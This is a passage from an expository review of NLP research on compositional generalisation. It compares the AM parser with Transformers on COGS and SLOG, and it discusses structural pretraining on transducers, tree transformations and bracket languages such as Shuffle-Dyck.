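Weißenhorn and colleagues compared such sequence models, which write the formula one token at a time, with the AM parser, which has composition built in. The AM parser represents a meaning as a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links. A network first assigns a piece of graph to each word that contributes to the meaning. The word "saw", for example, gets a point labelled "see" with empty slots for an agent and a theme. The network also predicts a tree that links the words, and labels each link with one of two operations. "Apply" fills an empty slot, and "Modify" attaches a modifier. A fixed program then carries out these operations.

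For "Ava saw a ball in a bowl", the program puts "bowl" into the slot of "in" and attaches the result to "ball". It then puts "ball" and "Ava" into the slots of "saw". If the sentence continues with "on a table", the program also puts "table" into the slot of "on" and attaches the result to "bowl". It can repeat these steps at any depth of nesting, as long as the network predicts the right pieces and links.

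The table compares the two approaches on a larger version of the training data, with 100 example sentences for each key word instead of one.

| | New uses of words (16 kinds) | Deeper clauses | Deeper prepositional phrases | Modifier moved to subject | All 21 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Transformer | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| AM parser | 100% | 100% | 41% | 49% | 94% |
| AM parser with word distances | 100% | 100% | 99% | 78% | 98% |

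The remaining two kinds concern names used as objects. Pretraining doesn't explain the gap between the AM parser and the Transformer, although only the AM parser had pretrained word vectors. BART, a pretrained sequence model, scored 83% overall but still failed on almost all the new structures.

The parser's success depended on more than its two operations. In COGS, a prepositional phrase always modifies the noun just before it, and Weißenhorn and colleagues suspected that the parser didn't reliably learn this convention from shallow sentences. They gave it the distance between words as an extra input, which raised its score on deeper phrases from 41% to 99%.

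Composition also helped little with individual words. With only one example per key word, the parser with word distances averaged 90% on new structures but 78% overall, compared with 88% overall for the best sequence model. The parser often produced a formula with the right structure but the wrong name, such as "Emma" for "Charlie".

Weißenhorn and colleagues also gave BART the correct constituency tree of every sentence, in both training and testing. Its overall score rose by only 3.2 points, mostly from better results on names, and it still failed on new structures. In another experiment, they trained BART to output the tree instead of the meaning. It got 1% to 8% of the new structures right, compared with 84% to 98% for a parser designed to build trees. BART therefore struggles with new structures whether it outputs trees or logical formulas, and it can't necessarily use a tree in its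 input to build something new.

### A harder test, and the effect of notation

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 17 kinds of new structure, three of which come from COGS. The others include questions such as "Who did Noah give the cake to?" and clauses nested in the middle of other clauses. The AM parser scored 70.8%. Two pretrained models, T5 and LLaMA, scored 40.6% and 40.1%, and a Transformer without pretraining scored 27.1%.

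The sequence models often linked a verb to the nearest noun. In "A cat on the mat froze", they tended to interpret the mat as the thing that froze. Modified nouns came right after the verb in the training sentences, so the data were compatible with a rule that modifiers belong only there, much as simple questions are compatible with a rule that moves the first auxiliary. None of the sequence models got a deeply nested sentence right if its formula was longer than any in training. T5 also failed on most deeply nested sentences with shorter formulas, whereas the AM parser got all the deeply nested sentences in this comparison right.

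However, the gap between T5 and the AM parser depends on how the formulas are written. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the COGS notation that strongly affected scores. For example, a model that has seen modified nouns only late in a sentence has never had to give one a low variable number, even if it can interpret the phrase correctly. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues added 200 standalone modified noun phrases, such as "the cat on the table", to the training data. They also ignored the order of a formula's parts and the choice of variable numbers when scoring answers.

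*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2024) tested T5 on a version of SLOG without numbered variables, where it scored 77.6%, higher than the AM parser's 70.8%. The two T5 scores come from different experiments, so training settings may account for some of the 37-point difference between them. The AM parser's graphs can also express more than the simpler notation. Still, the difference between the T5 scores is larger than the gap that first seemed to show the value of a built-in grammar. The simpler notation puts the meaning of a phrase inside the meaning of the larger phrase that contains it, so its brackets roughly follow the syntax tree, and choosing such a notation is therefore also a way to supply linguistic structure.

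These scores are also weak evidence about current language models. Two 2026 papers on SLOG still compare their systems with the 2023 results for T5 and LLaMA, and language models have improved greatly since then. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret anyway. Its pretraining data will have included countless sentences like "The cat on the mat froze", so only the translation into a formula would be new. Li and colleagues point out that T5 and LLaMA already have this problem, except perhaps with very deep nesting in the middle of a sentence, which hardly ever occurs in real text.

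### Pretraining on simple machines

The AM parser needs its own architecture and training procedure. *SIP* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2023) instead tried to give an ordinary Transformer a structural bias through pretraining, the same strategy as training on bracket languages. Its artificial data came from finite-state transducers, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and write another string.

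For example, a transducer with two states can delete the leading zeros from a number. In the first state, it writes nothing when it reads a 0. When it reads any other digit, it copies the digit and moves to the second state, where it copies everything. It therefore turns 0012 into 12.

*Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond* (Lindemann, 2025) gives a fuller account. The pretraining data came from 40,000 random transducers with at most four states. The network started from ByT5, a pretrained model that reads text byte by byte, and learned to produce a transducer's output from a description of the transducer and an input string. For a real task nobody knows the right transducer, so Lindemann replaced the description with 50 trainable vectors and fine-tuned the whole network on examples of the task.

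He first tested the method on new random transducers. One test used strings that passed through the same state more often than in training, and the other used strings that combined two steps that had never occurred together in training. For the machine that deletes zeros, the training data might contain 0012 and 2201 but no string in which opening zeros come directly before a 2, such as 0021.

| Extra pretraining | More repetitions | New combinations |
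|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 47.4% |
| Inputs and outputs only | 42.6% | 44.9% |
| With a learned code for each transducer | 61.3% | 57.3% |
| With a description of each transducer | 94.8% | 73.1% |

The second row is a control that uses the same strings without the descriptions. Practice on the strings alone achieved little, so most of the gain depended on giving the network a description of the machine it was imitating. The benefit was smaller for transducers with more states than those in pretraining. On strings of 90 to 110 symbols, the network scored only 3.4%, but further pretraining on long strings raised this to 81.5%.

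The method also helped with small amounts of real data. Lindemann fine-tuned networks on 100 words to convert spelling to pronunciation in seven languages with their own scripts, including Balinese and Coptic. Accuracy rose from 14.8% to 30.6%. But pretraining on a single trivial task, deleting repeated letters, gave 26.1%, so about 70% of the gain didn't require a variety of transducers. On simple text edits, such as changing "Jane Doe" to "J. Doe", accuracy with five examples rose from 45.7% to 91.9%. The version with a learned code for each transducer reached 94.5%.

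Lindemann then looked for the transducer's states inside the network. He trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's vector for each symbol and predicts which state the transducer would be in at that point. The probe was right for 99.3% of symbols, whereas guessing among the states that could read the next symbol gave 68.9%. A probe trained on ByT5 before the extra pretraining was right for 42.9%. The network had therefore learned to track the states, even though its training data didn't label them.

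The same probe, without further training, also recovered roughly the right states after the network had learned a new task from examples alone. When the recovered sequence of states was correct, the network's answer was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% otherwise. This is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses what the network learned about transducers, but weaker evidence that the network computes its answers from these states, since a probe shows only that the network encodes them.

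### Pretraining on tree transformations

A transducer has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of arbitrarily deep nesting. For semantic parsing, Lindemann and colleagues therefore used transformations of syntax trees. They automatically parsed 2.1 million English sentences into dependency trees and randomly assigned one of 14 operations to some of the grammatical relations. If the operation for objects adds a bracket, "Mary saw a cat" becomes "Mary saw ( obj a cat )". If it reverses the order, the result is "a cat Mary saw". The network, which started from T5, received the sentence and the list of operations but not the tree, so it had to infer the structure from the sentence and needs no parser after pretraining.

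The gains were large on some tasks with little data. With 100 examples of turning active sentences into passive ones, exact matches rose from 40.2% to 57.9%. On dividing sentences into basic phrases, they rose from 34.4% to 53.8%. A control network that learned to write out the trees of the same sentences reached 45.0% and 39.9%, so practice in using syntax helped more than exposure to it. The method did not improve exact matches on a third task, rewriting a sentence to emphasise its verb.

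The overall gain on SLOG was small. The next table also includes the earlier T5 result with numbered variables, averaged over the same groups.

| | T5, numbered variables | T5, simpler notation | T5 with tree transformations, simpler notation | AM parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers in new positions | 22.9% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| New gap positions | 0.2% | 81.4% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| New kinds of question | 71.7% | 82.4% | 84.8% | 57.0% |
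| New nesting depths | 40.0% | 71.1% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| All 17 kinds | 40.6% | 77.6% | 79.3% | 70.8% |

A gap is the place where a moved phrase would normally stand, such as the end of "Who did Noah give the cake to?" The tree transformations raised the scores for modifiers and nesting by about eight points each, but lowered the score for gaps by 34. The network that had learned only to write out trees scored 86.8% on gaps, so something about the transformations, rather than knowledge of English syntax, must have pushed the network towards the wrong generalisation. The overall gain of 1.7 points is no larger than the variation between random seeds.

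The method raised accuracy from 32.0% to 38.4% on flight questions with more conditions than any in training. A specialised architecture scored 41.4% on these questions, but it did worse on questions of ordinary length, at 76.6% against 84.2%.

Lindemann and colleagues had better evidence here that the network used what it had learned. They found attention heads that looked up the operation for a particular grammatical relation. After the network was fine-tuned on new artificial transformations, blocking the heads for the relations involved lowered accuracy by 30 points, while blocking randomly chosen look-up heads lowered it by less than one point.

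Explicit syntax has also helped with a less formal kind of meaning. *Explicitly Representing Syntax Improves Sentence-to-layout Prediction of Unexpected Situations* (2024) tests models that read a sentence and predict where the things it describes would appear in a picture. The models did much worse on situations unlikely to occur in their training data, but explicit syntax improved these predictions. Some of the models encoded the sentence together with its constituency tree, as Transformer Grammars do. Syntax probably helped here because unfamiliar scenes depend more on grammar. A model can place a rider above a horse because riders usually are, but it needs the sentence's structure if the horse is on top. The test uses unusual situations, but its sentence structures may be ordinary, so the result doesn't show that syntax would help with deeper nesting.

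### Sentences outside the grammar

The AM parser doesn't need annotated syntax trees for training, but the designer must supply its two operations and a way to convert formulas into graphs. The version that Li and colleagues tested also required that the links in a tree never cross. In "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", the link between "saw" and "what" has to cross the main verb, "say". The parser got every question of this kind wrong, and more examples wouldn't have helped, because the ban on crossing links is a hard prior that training can't override. Other versions of the parser allow crossing links.

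Other failures came from the parser's learned component. On questions about the objects of verbs such as "give", accuracy ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed, because the pieces of graph needed for the words in these questions were rare in training.

One way to deal with such failures is to write a better grammar. The system in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* uses rules that specify whether a word's arguments come before or after it, which the AM parser's operations don't record. With the same pretrained network, BERT, it scored 75.9%, about five points more than the AM parser. It was better on all five kinds of sentence in which a modifier or gap moves, by 29.9 points on average, but worse on all six kinds that test nesting, by 31.9 points. The paper attributes the gain to word order. But word order can't explain the loss on nesting, so the two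 systems must differ in some other important way, which may also have contributed to the gain.

Replacing BERT with a larger network, DeBERTa, raised the score to 90.7%. This was the best of nine networks, and two other large ones scored just under 70%, so the result depends a lot on choosing the network that did best on the test. The grammar has 26 types and 37 rules, and four of the types were added for the relative clauses and questions in SLOG, so part of the success comes from the designer knowing which constructions the test would contain.

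Learning the rules removes some of this work. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, trained a network that repeatedly updates each word using only its neighbours. It scored 67.3% overall and at least 99% on 11 of the 17 kinds of sentence. The network learned from parses produced by hand-written rules, so it still depends partly on a designer's grammar.

Like the AM parser, the network failed completely on some patterns. It scored 41.4% on questions with modified nouns, but when Wei sorted these into ten finer patterns, the network got every sentence right in six and every sentence wrong in the other four. SLOG's training data include questions such as "What did Emma see?", so the network's failures on object questions must be failures to extend a pattern it had seen. Wei instead attributes them to the absence of questions from the training data.

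Lindemann's random transducers require no linguistic description, while the tree transformations require a good parser for the language. Neither method limits what the network can produce after fine-tuning. For example, no small transducer can change "Jane Doe" to "Doe Jane", because it would need to store the whole first name. Yet pretraining on transducers raised accuracy on this task from 11.8% to 92.4%. However, errors are harder to predict than with the AM parser, whose failure on crossing links follows from its design. Nothing in the design of the tree transformations suggested that they would make gaps harder.

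## Training on bracket languages before real text

Pre-pretraining on brackets follows the same strategy as pretraining on random transducers but uses even simpler artificial data. The network is trained, often for only 500 weight updates, to predict each bracket in a long string from those before it. Researchers then restart the learning-rate schedule and switch to ordinary text.

In a Dyck language the pairs nest:

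( [ { } ] )

In Shuffle-Dyck they can cross:

( [ { ] ) }

In a common version there are 64 types of bracket, written as numbers, and at each step the program opens or closes a bracket with equal probability. Suppose a string starts with ( [ {. In the nested language only the last of these can close next, so } has a probability of 1/2. In Shuffle-Dyck the program picks at random among the open types, so ), ] and } each have a probability of 1/6. In both languages, a network must track which brackets are open to predict well, but only the nested language requires it to track their order.

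### Crossing against nesting

Human language contains both nested and crossing links. In "The man that the dog bit hired a lawyer", the link between "dog" and "bit" lies inside the link between "man" and "hired". In "Ann and Bob ate beans and potatoes, respectively", the link from Ann to the beans crosses the link from Bob to the potatoes. Swiss German puts no fixed limit on how many links between verbs and their objects can cross in this way. Some linguists nevertheless regard recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases of the same kind, as the crucial bias that makes language learnable, and perhaps the only one.

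Papadimitriou and Jurafsky compared the two patterns by training a network the size of GPT-2 on a billion tokens of each artificial language, then on 63 to 129 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Perplexity on the text was lowest after crossing brackets, followed by nested brackets, a language in which each block of ten random tokens appeared twice, and finally random tokens. The order was the same in English, Japanese and Basque. Mixing 1% of the crossing language into the nested one also lowered perplexity significantly.

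The distances between paired brackets were the same in both languages, so this result is good evidence that the crossing itself mattered. It is weaker evidence against the linguists' theory, which concerns what a child needs. A transformer can attend directly to hundreds of earlier tokens, so it may benefit from different preparation than a learner with a small memory.

### Structure that a transformer can learn

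Nested brackets may also have done worse because they are hard for transformers to learn properly. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that a good artificial language must have hierarchical structure, and that a transformer must be able to learn a rule for it that still works on strings longer than those in training.

They judge the second condition by whether a program in C-RASP can recognise the language. C-RASP is a restricted programming language that works mainly by counting symbols, and earlier research suggested that it predicts which rules transformers can extend to longer strings. Counting is enough to recognise Shuffle-Dyck, which requires only that, for each type of bracket, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

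A program cannot check nested brackets of several types by counting alone. Suppose a string begins with 1,000 opening brackets, each either round or square. In the nested language, each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences requires a different ending, so the program must store 1,000 bits to check the rest. In Shuffle-Dyck it only needs to store how many were round, which has 1,001 possible values and takes about ten bits.

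Hu and colleagues tested this idea on a network with 160 million parameters, trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. The table shows the network's loss on new web text (the logarithm of its perplexity) and its BLiMP score. For each artificial language with structure, the table gives the result for the best length of the first phase.

| First phase | Loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% |
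| Shuffle-Dyck, 64 types | 3.741 | 71.8% |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | 3.743 | 71.9% |
| Nested brackets, one type | 3.760 | 71.7% |
| Strings written twice, as in 123123 | 3.792 | 71.4% |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | 71.2% |
| Random zeros and ones | 3.810 | 71.2% |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 71.0% |

Random strings were worse than no first phase, so extra training steps don't explain the gain from brackets. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's earlier work mainly used random tokens for comparison, so the gain they found may partly reflect harm from the random tokens. In a stricter control, Hu and colleagues generated strings in which single brackets, pairs or triples occurred as often as in Shuffle-Dyck, but brackets didn't have to match. These strings helped less than real Shuffle-Dyck, though those based on triple frequencies helped more than those based on pair frequencies.

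The results support the first condition better than the second. Nested brackets of 64 types fail the second condition, yet their loss was almost the same as Shuffle-Dyck's. Nested brackets of one type meet both conditions but did worse than both of those languages. Shuffle-Dyck's main advantage was speed, since it worked best after 500 steps and the 64-type nested language needed about 1,000. Even the first condition is hard to apply, because researchers disagree about which languages meet it. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky used crossing brackets as their example of structure without recursion, whereas Hu and colleagues count the same kind of language as hierarchical.

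Hu and colleagues tried bracket training phases of 500 to 4,000 steps. For every language that helped, the loss started to rise again once the phase passed a certain length, presumably because a long phase adapts the weights to brackets in ways that later training has to undo.

The paper gives too little attention to the last row of the table, where a separate phase of 500 steps on other web text saved the network about 3,300 steps of its main training. If the network had been learning efficiently from random weights, 500 steps of text should have saved about 500. Much of the benefit may therefore come from any useful first phase followed by a restart, perhaps because this network's random starting weights were poorly chosen.

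### How a small gain saves a third of the text

To express a gain as a saving, let y₁ be the number of tokens that a network without a first phase reads in its whole training. Let x be the number of bracket tokens in the first phase, and y₂ the number of text tokens after which the bracket-trained network reaches the same loss. The saving is

1 − (x + y₂)/y₁.

A network with a billion parameters needed 1.63 billion tokens (y₁) when it trained on text alone. When it trained on Shuffle-Dyck first, it needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, including about 0.03 billion bracket tokens, a saving of about 33%. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

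The saving of a third reflects only a small difference between the networks at the end of training. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, put the difference at about 0.6% in loss, or 2% in perplexity. Loss falls so slowly late in training that even a small difference corresponds to a lot of text. The network was also trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, when a common rule of thumb is about 20, and a head start matters most early in training.

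Hu and colleagues also tested whether a network still used what it had learned from brackets after training on text. They identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the network on text, and then disabled the other heads. The network predicted text better with the bracket heads than with a random half. The heads that formed during bracket training were therefore still in use, which is more direct evidence of transfer than a lower loss.

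### A language based on grammatical theory

If brackets help because they resemble syntax, a language with more of the properties of syntax should help more. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a language, based on the Minimalist Program, Chomsky's later theory of grammar. Three operations build its structures. Merge combines two units into a phrase. Agree matches a feature such as plural between subject and verb. Move copies a phrase to an earlier position and leaves a trace, as with "who" in "Who did Noah see?" The resulting trees are written as brackets, labels and traces, without the words.

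They trained a billion-parameter network on this language, called MP-STRUCT, for 500 steps and then on web text for 25,000. In one run, it needed 15,755 steps of text to match the final loss of a network trained only on web text for 25,000 steps, a saving of 35% after counting the first 500 steps. The average saving over three seeds was 29%, the same as for Shuffle-Dyck, so the grammatical theory in MP-STRUCT saved no more training than crossing brackets did. Leaving out any of the three operations raised the final loss, so the details of the design had some effect. MP-STRUCT scored 75.5% on BLiMP, compared with 75.8% without a first phase and 76.4% for Shuffle-Dyck.

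A simplified version, MP-STRUCT Core, saved 31%. It keeps the fixed order of phrases and puts a marker next to each pair of linked brackets, which makes it easier to find the partner of a closing bracket. Mita and colleagues conclude that it outperforms Shuffle-Dyck, but the savings varied by more than five percentage points between seeds, so its two-point lead could be chance. The result is more useful for showing that the second condition of Hu and colleagues isn't necessary, since no C-RASP program can recognise MP-STRUCT Core. Meeting both conditions isn't sufficient either, since nested brackets of one type gave no saving here.

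Grammatical theory did make a difference in one test. When Mita and colleagues trained the networks on English written backwards, the one first trained on Shuffle-Dyck learned it about as easily as normal English, but the one first trained on MP-STRUCT had more difficulty. Unlike Shuffle-Dyck, MP-STRUCT has a direction, because Move always copies a phrase to the left. MP-STRUCT therefore gave the network a more specific bias, though it didn't make learning normal English any faster.

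### Six languages and three seeds

Most of these results came from English and from a single network design. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the experiment in English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish. They used nested and crossing brackets, with 64 or 128 bracket types, and the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 tokenisers. They ran all 48 combinations on the smallest of their three network sizes, with three seeds each.

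| | Gain with all three seeds | Mixed | Loss with all three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama tokeniser | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma tokeniser | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| English, both tokenisers | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Other languages, both tokenisers | 13 | 21 | 6 |

In 22 of the 48 combinations, changing the seed turned a gain into a loss or the reverse. If every run were equally likely to gain or lose, about six combinations would gain with all three seeds and about six would lose with all three. In the study, 20 gained with all three and six lost with all three, so bracket training seems to help more often than expected by chance, particularly in English. But a single run, such as the one behind the 33% saving, is poor evidence for any particular set-up.

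The two tokenisers treat the artificial language differently, which could explain part of the gap between them. Unlike the Llama tokeniser, the Gemma tokeniser splits numbers into digits, so bracket 209 becomes three tokens and the network must first learn which digits belong together. With the Llama tokeniser, nested brackets usually did better than crossing ones, the reverse of the original finding. Only nested brackets with 128 types gave a consistent gain in all six languages.

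Riazhskykh and colleagues also tested whether the content of the prior mattered. If training on Shuffle-Dyck biases a network towards crossing links, it should help most in languages where such links are common. They found no stable relationship between the gains and how common crossing links were, and almost none between the gains and more than 20 other properties of the languages. All six languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so a wider sample might still show a relationship.

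### Equal compute and better starting weights

In compute-matched experiments, Stern and colleagues used part of a fixed budget to train on Shuffle-Dyck or another artificial language. They tuned the network's size and training settings separately for each method and budget. The table shows bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the network's predictions. Lower is better.

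| Total calculations | Text only | 1% on brackets | 5% on brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9794 | 0.9802 | 0.9828 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9234 | 0.9248 | 0.9270 |
| 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8733 | 0.8765 | 0.8763 |

Text alone was best in every row, though by less than 0.4%. Brackets didn't help a larger network either, one with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them again was better than using the computation for brackets. This is less surprising given an earlier finding that the first few repetitions of a text are nearly as useful to a model as new text.

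Brackets did help when Stern and colleagues used them in addition to a small amount of text. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, a 336-million-parameter network predicted text better if it was first trained on Shuffle-Dyck. With a billion tokens the gain disappeared, at least when the network started from well-chosen random weights. Theory predicts this pattern for a prior that is roughly right but adds little once data are plentiful. BLiMP scores did not clearly improve with any of the three amounts of text.

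Stern and colleagues found that the choice of initial random weights mattered more than the artificial data. They repeated another group's experiment with neural cellular automata, which are grids of coloured cells that change from step to step according to a random rule. Training on these grids before about nine billion tokens of text lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Drawing the initial token vectors from a narrower range of random values lowered it by 9.0% without any grids, and adding the grids then gave no further gain.

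Stern and colleagues didn't repeat Hu and colleagues' billion-parameter experiment, so they haven't shown that its gain has the same cause. The 33% saving already includes the compute spent on bracket tokens, so the way compute was counted can't explain the gain. Poor starting weights might explain it, and they would also explain why 500 steps of ordinary text helped so much in the earlier experiment.

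Stern and colleagues suggest that networks may forget what they learn from brackets. Their networks got worse at predicting brackets as soon as training switched to text. Mixing brackets into every batch of text prevented this but didn't significantly improve the prediction of text. If forgetting were the main problem, preventing it should have helped more. Hu and colleagues also found that a network can lose the ability to predict brackets while it keeps using the attention heads that training on brackets helped to form.

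### Gains up to seven billion parameters

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports a more favourable result for larger networks. Its researchers trained networks of 500 million, one billion and three billion parameters on four mixtures of web text, computer code and mathematics. Each network read 21 billion tokens of text, with or without 500 steps of training on Shuffle-Dyck beforehand. The researchers averaged each network's scores on ten tests of reading comprehension, science, common sense and word prediction.

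Shuffle-Dyck raised this average by 0.8 points in the smallest networks, 1.4 in the middle ones and 1.3 in the largest. Using other text for the 500 steps changed the average by −0.2 to +0.4 points. In longer training, the bracket-trained three-billion-parameter networks were still ahead after 100 billion tokens of text, by 1.6 points on one mixture and 1.2 on another. On the second mixture, the bracket-trained network scored higher after 63 billion tokens (62.3) than the plain one did after 84 billion (62.0). A bracket-trained seven-billion-parameter network led by 1.0 point after 75.5 billion tokens.

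These figures come mostly from single runs, and not every mixture benefited. On a mixture with many academic papers, brackets lowered the average by 0.5 points at one billion parameters and made no difference at three billion. Raising the share of mathematics in another mixture from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at about two points, so mathematics wasn't the reason. Removing all web text, leaving only code and mathematics, almost eliminated the gain.

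Grammar scores didn't reliably improve along with scores on the other tests. BLiMP scores rose in nine of the 12 combinations of size and mixture, but the average rise was larger than its variation between checkpoints (versions of a network saved during training) in only one. In the longer runs, the BLiMP difference for one mixture swung from +3.1 to −15.5 points. Such a large fall probably reflects an unstable score more than any effect of brackets on grammar.

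Verbatim retrieval, a different measure, improved in all 12 combinations. It tests how well a network predicts a passage in which a list of words appears twice. The researchers conclude that training on brackets teaches a network to find things far back in the text, as it must when matching a closing bracket to its opening one. The tests with the largest gains fit this explanation, including one in which the missing last word can be worked out only from the whole passage.

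The researchers also compared different kinds of artificial data in models with three billion parameters. Shuffle-Dyck raised the average by 1.3 points, cellular automata by 1.2 and MP-STRUCT Core by 0.9. Cellular automata have no grammar, which makes a purely grammatical explanation unlikely. Training on removing duplicates from a list, such as turning 1 2 2 into 1 2, lowered the average by 7.2 points. According to the researchers, this task fails because a network can solve it by tracking which tokens it has seen, without finding any particular earlier position.

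But the same is true of Shuffle-Dyck. The C-RASP analysis shows that a running count for each type of bracket is enough. The program closes an open type at random, so the position of the opening bracket doesn't matter. The retrieval score is also an average over the whole passage, including words outside the repeated list, so it can improve because the network predicts text better in general. At seven billion parameters, the ten-test average was already 0.5 and 0.3 points higher at the first two measurements, when retrieval was very slightly worse. The evidence against a grammatical explanation is therefore stronger than the evidence for retrieval.

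### A copying circuit, and a change in the ranking

Identifying what a network carries over is easier when the first phase uses a real language. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 127 million parameters on up to 100 million words of English, German or Turkish, or on Shuffle-Dyck. They then replaced its vocabulary and token vectors, keeping only the body of the network, and trained it on different English text.

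After 10 million words of this text, perplexity was up to 45% lower for networks first trained on English, 37% lower for Turkish, 35% for German and 11% for Shuffle-Dyck. Evidently, a network can learn something from Turkish that helps with English even when it no longer has any Turkish words.

Most of this advantage came from an induction circuit, a small mechanism for copying. If a text contains "a b c" and later "a b", the circuit predicts "c". One attention head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "c" is marked "after b". When "b" appears again, a second head finds a position with that mark and copies its token. The circuit works for any tokens, whatever they mean.

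Fittschen and colleagues tested the circuit's importance by copying the first layer and six heads of the circuit from the English-trained network into one with random weights. After 30 million words of text, this network had 79% of the full advantage, compared with 37% when they copied the same layer and six random heads. Randomising the circuit's weights in the original network removed nearly all of the advantage. They also built the circuit by hand, using measurements of the English-trained network but none of its weights. The resulting network had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the network that had started on English and 88.4 for one that started from random weights.

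Early in training, then, a general copying mechanism helped as much as 100 million words of English. The mechanism contains no grammar, so a large early gain from pre-pretraining needn't mean a network has learned anything about the structure of language. The gain also fades, because a network that starts from random weights forms its own copying circuit after about 15 to 30 million words.

The table gives perplexities for networks whose first phase was 100 million words long. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the tokeniser changes with the amount of text.

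| Later English text | No first phase | English first | Shuffle-Dyck first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 250.4 | 137.5 | 242.6 |
| 30 million words | 90.2 | 70.9 | 82.9 |
| 300 million words | 33.2 | 32.9 | 32.2 |

English was the better start at 30 million words, but by 300 million words, starting with Shuffle-Dyck gave lower perplexity in all three seeds. This lead depends on one length of bracket training, as shorter phases of Shuffle-Dyck ended within about 1% of the network with no first phase. The cause of the lead is unknown. Networks trained on Shuffle-Dyck don't form a copying circuit any earlier than random ones do, which is another reason to doubt that brackets mainly teach this kind of retrieval.

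A first phase on real language can also do harm if it is too short. Networks trained first on only one million words of English had a perplexity of 317.9 after a further 10 million words of text, far worse than networks with no first phase. Fittschen and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### Why the two largest tests disagree

The experiments with the most text reach opposite conclusions about whether brackets are worth the trouble. They differ in several ways at once.

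| | Stern and colleagues | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Prediction of new text | Average over ten tests |
| Computation for brackets | Taken from a fixed total | Added to the training on text |
| Starting weights | A scheme chosen after comparing three | One scheme throughout |
| Largest networks | 881 million parameters, 50 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens; 7 billion parameters, 75.5 billion tokens |
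| Runs per result | Three | Mostly one |

The bracket-trained network received extra training, but this explains little of its advantage. The 500 steps of brackets added about 5% to the shorter runs at three billion parameters and 1% to the longest. The same number of extra steps on text brought almost no gain. The bracket phase used about one billion tokens, while the bracket-trained network matched the plain one with at least 21 billion fewer tokens of text. It would still have been ahead on the ten tests if the bracket phase had counted against the budget.

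The different measures could explain more of the difference between the results, because two networks can predict text equally well on average and still differ on particular tasks. The larger study doesn't claim that brackets improved text prediction. However, Stern and colleagues also gave their 881-million-parameter networks 22 other tests and found no overall gain, while the larger study found an average gain of 1.4 points at almost the same size. The measures could be the whole explanation only if the gain depends on which tests the researchers chose.

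Model size can't be the main reason the two studies disagree, since they do so even at around one billion parameters or fewer. Stern and colleagues trained no larger models, so the effect of size beyond that is an open question.

That leaves the starting weights as the most plausible technical cause. If the plain networks in the larger study started from unsuitable weights, the bracket phase may simply have repaired them. But 500 steps of text should have repaired them too, and those steps hardly helped. The studies also handle the switch to text differently. Stern and colleagues replace the token vectors, which may discard something useful, while the larger study keeps every weight.

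An experiment at one billion parameters could distinguish between these explanations. It would use the larger study's text, ten tests and starting weights, then repeat the runs with starting weights tuned for a network without brackets. Under each scheme, some networks would train first on Shuffle-Dyck, some would train first on other text, and some would skip the first phase. All would use the same total computation, with learning rates tuned separately. Each condition would need at least five seeds, with the bracket phase repeated for every seed.

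If the lead on the ten tests disappears with the better starting weights, brackets were making up for poor ones. If the lead remains while text prediction stays the same, both studies' findings hold, and brackets improve some abilities that don't show up in an average over all text. A lead on both measures would mean that something else in Stern and colleagues' set-up prevented a gain, and replacing the token vectors would be the first thing to test.

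## Parse trees and grammar books given to models already trained

A model trained on billions of words has had plenty of opportunity to learn grammar. Researchers have still tried to add explicit grammar afterwards by training such models to parse, attaching parse trees to their inputs, or putting a grammar book in the prompt. These additions often haven't improved performance, which can have three different explanations.

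When a parse tree or grammar book doesn't help a trained model, the model may already have learned the grammar. In that case the description is redundant for English but could still help with a language the model has hardly seen. The model may instead be unable to use the format, and presenting the same facts differently would help. Or the task may not need grammar, so even a perfect description would make no difference.

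### Teaching a trained model to parse

Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, further trained two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa (a similar model trained on more text), on English sentences with hand-made dependency trees. They scored whether word i depends on word j by computing xᵢWxⱼᵀ plus a bias, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the network's output vectors for the two words. They kept this scorer small so that most of the learning had to happen inside the network. BERT learned to attach 91.9% of words correctly.

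They then fine-tuned the models on four kinds of question and compared them with copies fine-tuned without the parsing step. The second column in the table shows results for sentence pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut described earlier fails.

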